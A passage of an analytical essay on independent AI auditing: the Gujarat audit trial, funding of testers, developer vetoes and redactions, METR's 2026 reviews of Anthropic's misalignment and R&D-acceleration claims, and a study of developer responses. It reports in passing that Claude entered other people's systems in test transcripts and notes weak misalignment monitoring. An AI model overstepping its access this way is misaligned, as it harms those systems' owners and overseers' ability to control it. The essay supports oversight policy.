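
The best experimental evidence on who should pay and choose auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential there have had to commission a yearly audit and send it to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

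But the plants still chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, or a little under $500. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper measurements would have cost more than that at most plants, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions. They chose half of the plants in each region at random and changed four things for them:

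- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the repeat measurements.

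Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

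The four changes were introduced together, so the trial could not show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

For AI, the trial is most relevant to results that a second team can measure again. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network in three of ten attempts, another team can repeat the runs on the same version. The trial is much less relevant to a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because a second team can't measure that again, and nobody can pay an auditor for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

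Spot checks would also have to cover a larger share of audits in AI, because there are so few audits. Suppose a Gujarat auditor falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being measured again. The auditor would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check. At the same rate, an evaluator that wrote three misleading reviews in a year would have a 51% chance of escaping. Lowering that to 11% would require repeating more than half of the reviews.

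AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat case in two other ways. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as some Gujarat auditors apparently did, so there is less misconduct for reform to remove. Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant, whereas truthful reports about AI developers will probably have less effect where no official has the power to act on them.

### Ways to fund and choose testers

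The same tester can have several sources of money, and random assignment can go with any of them. Each arrangement has a different weakness.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fee | The developer hires and pays the tester | The tester may go easy to win the next contract |
| Pooled levy | Developers pay into one fund, and a separate body hires testers | Developers may lobby to control the fund or keep it small |
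| Philanthropy | Donors pay, and the tester charges developers nothing | Donors' concerns shape the work, and the tester still needs access |
| State funding | Taxpayers pay for a public tester | Politicians can cut its budget or stop it publishing |
| Random assignment | A separate body draws the tester by lot | Few teams qualify, and the draw may pick one that suits the job badly |

A levy on developers, with a separate body assigning the testers, looks like the best of these options for commercial audits. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million, three times the American testing centre's reported allocation. The body could choose from a shortlist of teams qualified to test for the particular danger, so that a virology group would not be assigned to test hacking. A developer could object to a team only by naming a conflict of interest or a security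 problem.

Developers could set this up without a new law. Under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, each company is supposed to find its own auditor, and the signatories could agree to let someone else choose. But a developer could leave a voluntary fund as soon as it disliked a result, so a statute would make the arrangement more secure.

### Who controls the text

A developer that can block reports can distort the public record without editing any of them. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them seriously critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, two of them critical, and conclude that problems turn up 25% of the time when the true figure is 40%. Even an unused veto may distort the record, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften criticism in advance.

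An outsider can easily misread a log or describe an old version of a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to point out such factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A reviewer could publish the developer's comments next to the final text so that readers could judge what changed.

Some arrangements also fall between a veto and full editorial freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. The companies could ask for redactions or withdraw, but they had no right to approve the final text. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions. The right to withdraw is still a kind of veto, since a company that disliked the early findings could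 have left before METR published them. But with four companies taking part together, one that dropped out would have been conspicuous.

The US government's classified tests are harder to judge than any of these, because the public may not even learn the conclusion.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

In its risk report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On 20 October METR published a review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

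The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

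This is less reassuring than "low risk" suggests, because it stops applying as models improve. The review came out 97 days after the period it covered, and Anthropic had released a new model in the meantime.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public this without describing the examples, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see private evidence.

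Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic does not appear to have bought a favourable review. METR is a nonprofit that depends on donors, and its stated practice has been to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models.

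Critics worry more about other ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued a month before the review that METR lacked independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An auditor with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

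The point about authority is correct. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The point about independence is harder to settle. In three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that came out between May and November, METR criticised the evidence but agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk was low, but so might one who was willing to criticise a friend's reasoning but reluctant to reject the conclusion. A second team with no such ties could read the same private documents and reach its own view, which would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

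### What Anthropic did next

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

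According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and used the company's equipment. They did not depend financially on Anthropic, but they could do this work only as long as it gave them access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could no longer veto METR's conclusions, though it could still require some redactions.

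Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators in September, so the review did not cause this change. METR's next two documents, both published on 5 November, dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and showed what the new terms meant in practice.

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

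Anthropic let METR see the less confident version, and nothing suggests that the company invented the number. But a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such an estimate, and "not yet" hid that uncertainty from everyone except METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

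For the accompanying assessment, METR had far more evidence but could publish less of it. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. Outside experts who might have helped to interpret it couldn't see it.

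The October review was published in full, although Anthropic could have blocked it. By the November assessment the company no longer had a veto, but the published version left out most of the best evidence. The new terms were still an improvement, because a company can no longer suppress a bad verdict, but readers have to trust METR more than before because they can't see that evidence.

### What to publish, and who should see the rest

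An evaluator can publish a great deal without helping anyone break into a network or grow a virus. It can report the model version, the access it had, how long it worked, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. It can also publish its contract with the developer, including who paid and who could change the text. Most of this information would have helped readers judge the tests of 2026.

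An evaluator can publish how a software exploit works once most users have installed the fix, but there is no comparable point at which it can publish dangerous biological details. In biology, it could release the number of questions, the scores and a description of the skills tested, and share the questions and answers only with a few qualified specialists.

Some redactions protect commercial secrets. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety reason, if faster rivals would make everyone less careful, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. It justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a regulator or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms, since neither is building a rival model. Commercial secrets also lose value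 with time, so a developer could agree to release them after a year unless it could show that doing so would still cause harm.

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The board needs the full report because executives might otherwise be the only people in the company who know about a bad result. People whose systems a model has attacked should immediately receive the parts that concern them, regardless of who sees the rest.

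Readers also need to know how much the missing parts matter. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In November it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A table like the one from November would be a sensible minimum for every outside assessment.

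Cotra wants more than this because, she argues, researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Unlike accountants, who already have rules to apply, researchers still need the evidence to work out what the rules for frontier models should be. Her argument is strong for evidence about research speed or monitoring, which can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, but weak for exploits and pathogens, because the benefit to science would rarely justify the danger.

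### Whether findings change decisions

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest study of whether developers act on outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

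They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

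The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, and developers may not have ignored all of them. A company may have fixed a problem quietly, perhaps because announcing the fix would have shown attackers where to look. It may have been working on the fix already and seen no reason to credit an outsider, or it may have replaced the model soon afterwards. For a majority of the 179 findings to have led to a fix, at least 65 of the 154 without a documented response would need to have led to an unannounced one. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check. The study also can't show whether the 25 documented responses worked. Casper, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*,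 has argued for stronger outside scrutiny before, but the researchers required explicit attribution, a clear rule that others can apply to the same reports.

The definition also leaves out some effects of outside scrutiny. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR found that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which would give readers better information without making the model safer.

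Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered other people's systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, which had not yet reviewed anything. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

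The UK AI Security Institute's accident with Mythos 5, which it reported on 4 August, led to a more visible response. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited that report, along with the company's own incidents, and announced changes. According to Cotra, these included slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. On 23 October, the company published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report. Anthropic was responding to several incidents at once, so the institute can't claim sole credit for the changes, but outsiders can at least follow the steps from the finding to the response.

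The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response and follow-up could make developers more consistent. A simple version would give a developer 30 days to answer each serious finding by describing a fix, explaining why it accepts the risk, or disputing the result with its own evidence. The evaluator would then test any fix, and both would publish what they safely could. Developers need the right to dispute a finding because outside tests contain mistakes, and a rushed repair can make a model worse.

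An unsafe model might still be on sale for those 30 days. For the most serious findings, somebody would need the power to restrict it sooner, and no evaluator has that power. A duty to answer would also fail if a developer could satisfy it with a vague promise, so the follow-up test matters more than the written answer. Large customers could ask for both before any law requires them. A hospital group choosing between two models could ask each developer what serious problems outsiders had found, what it did about each one, and who checked.
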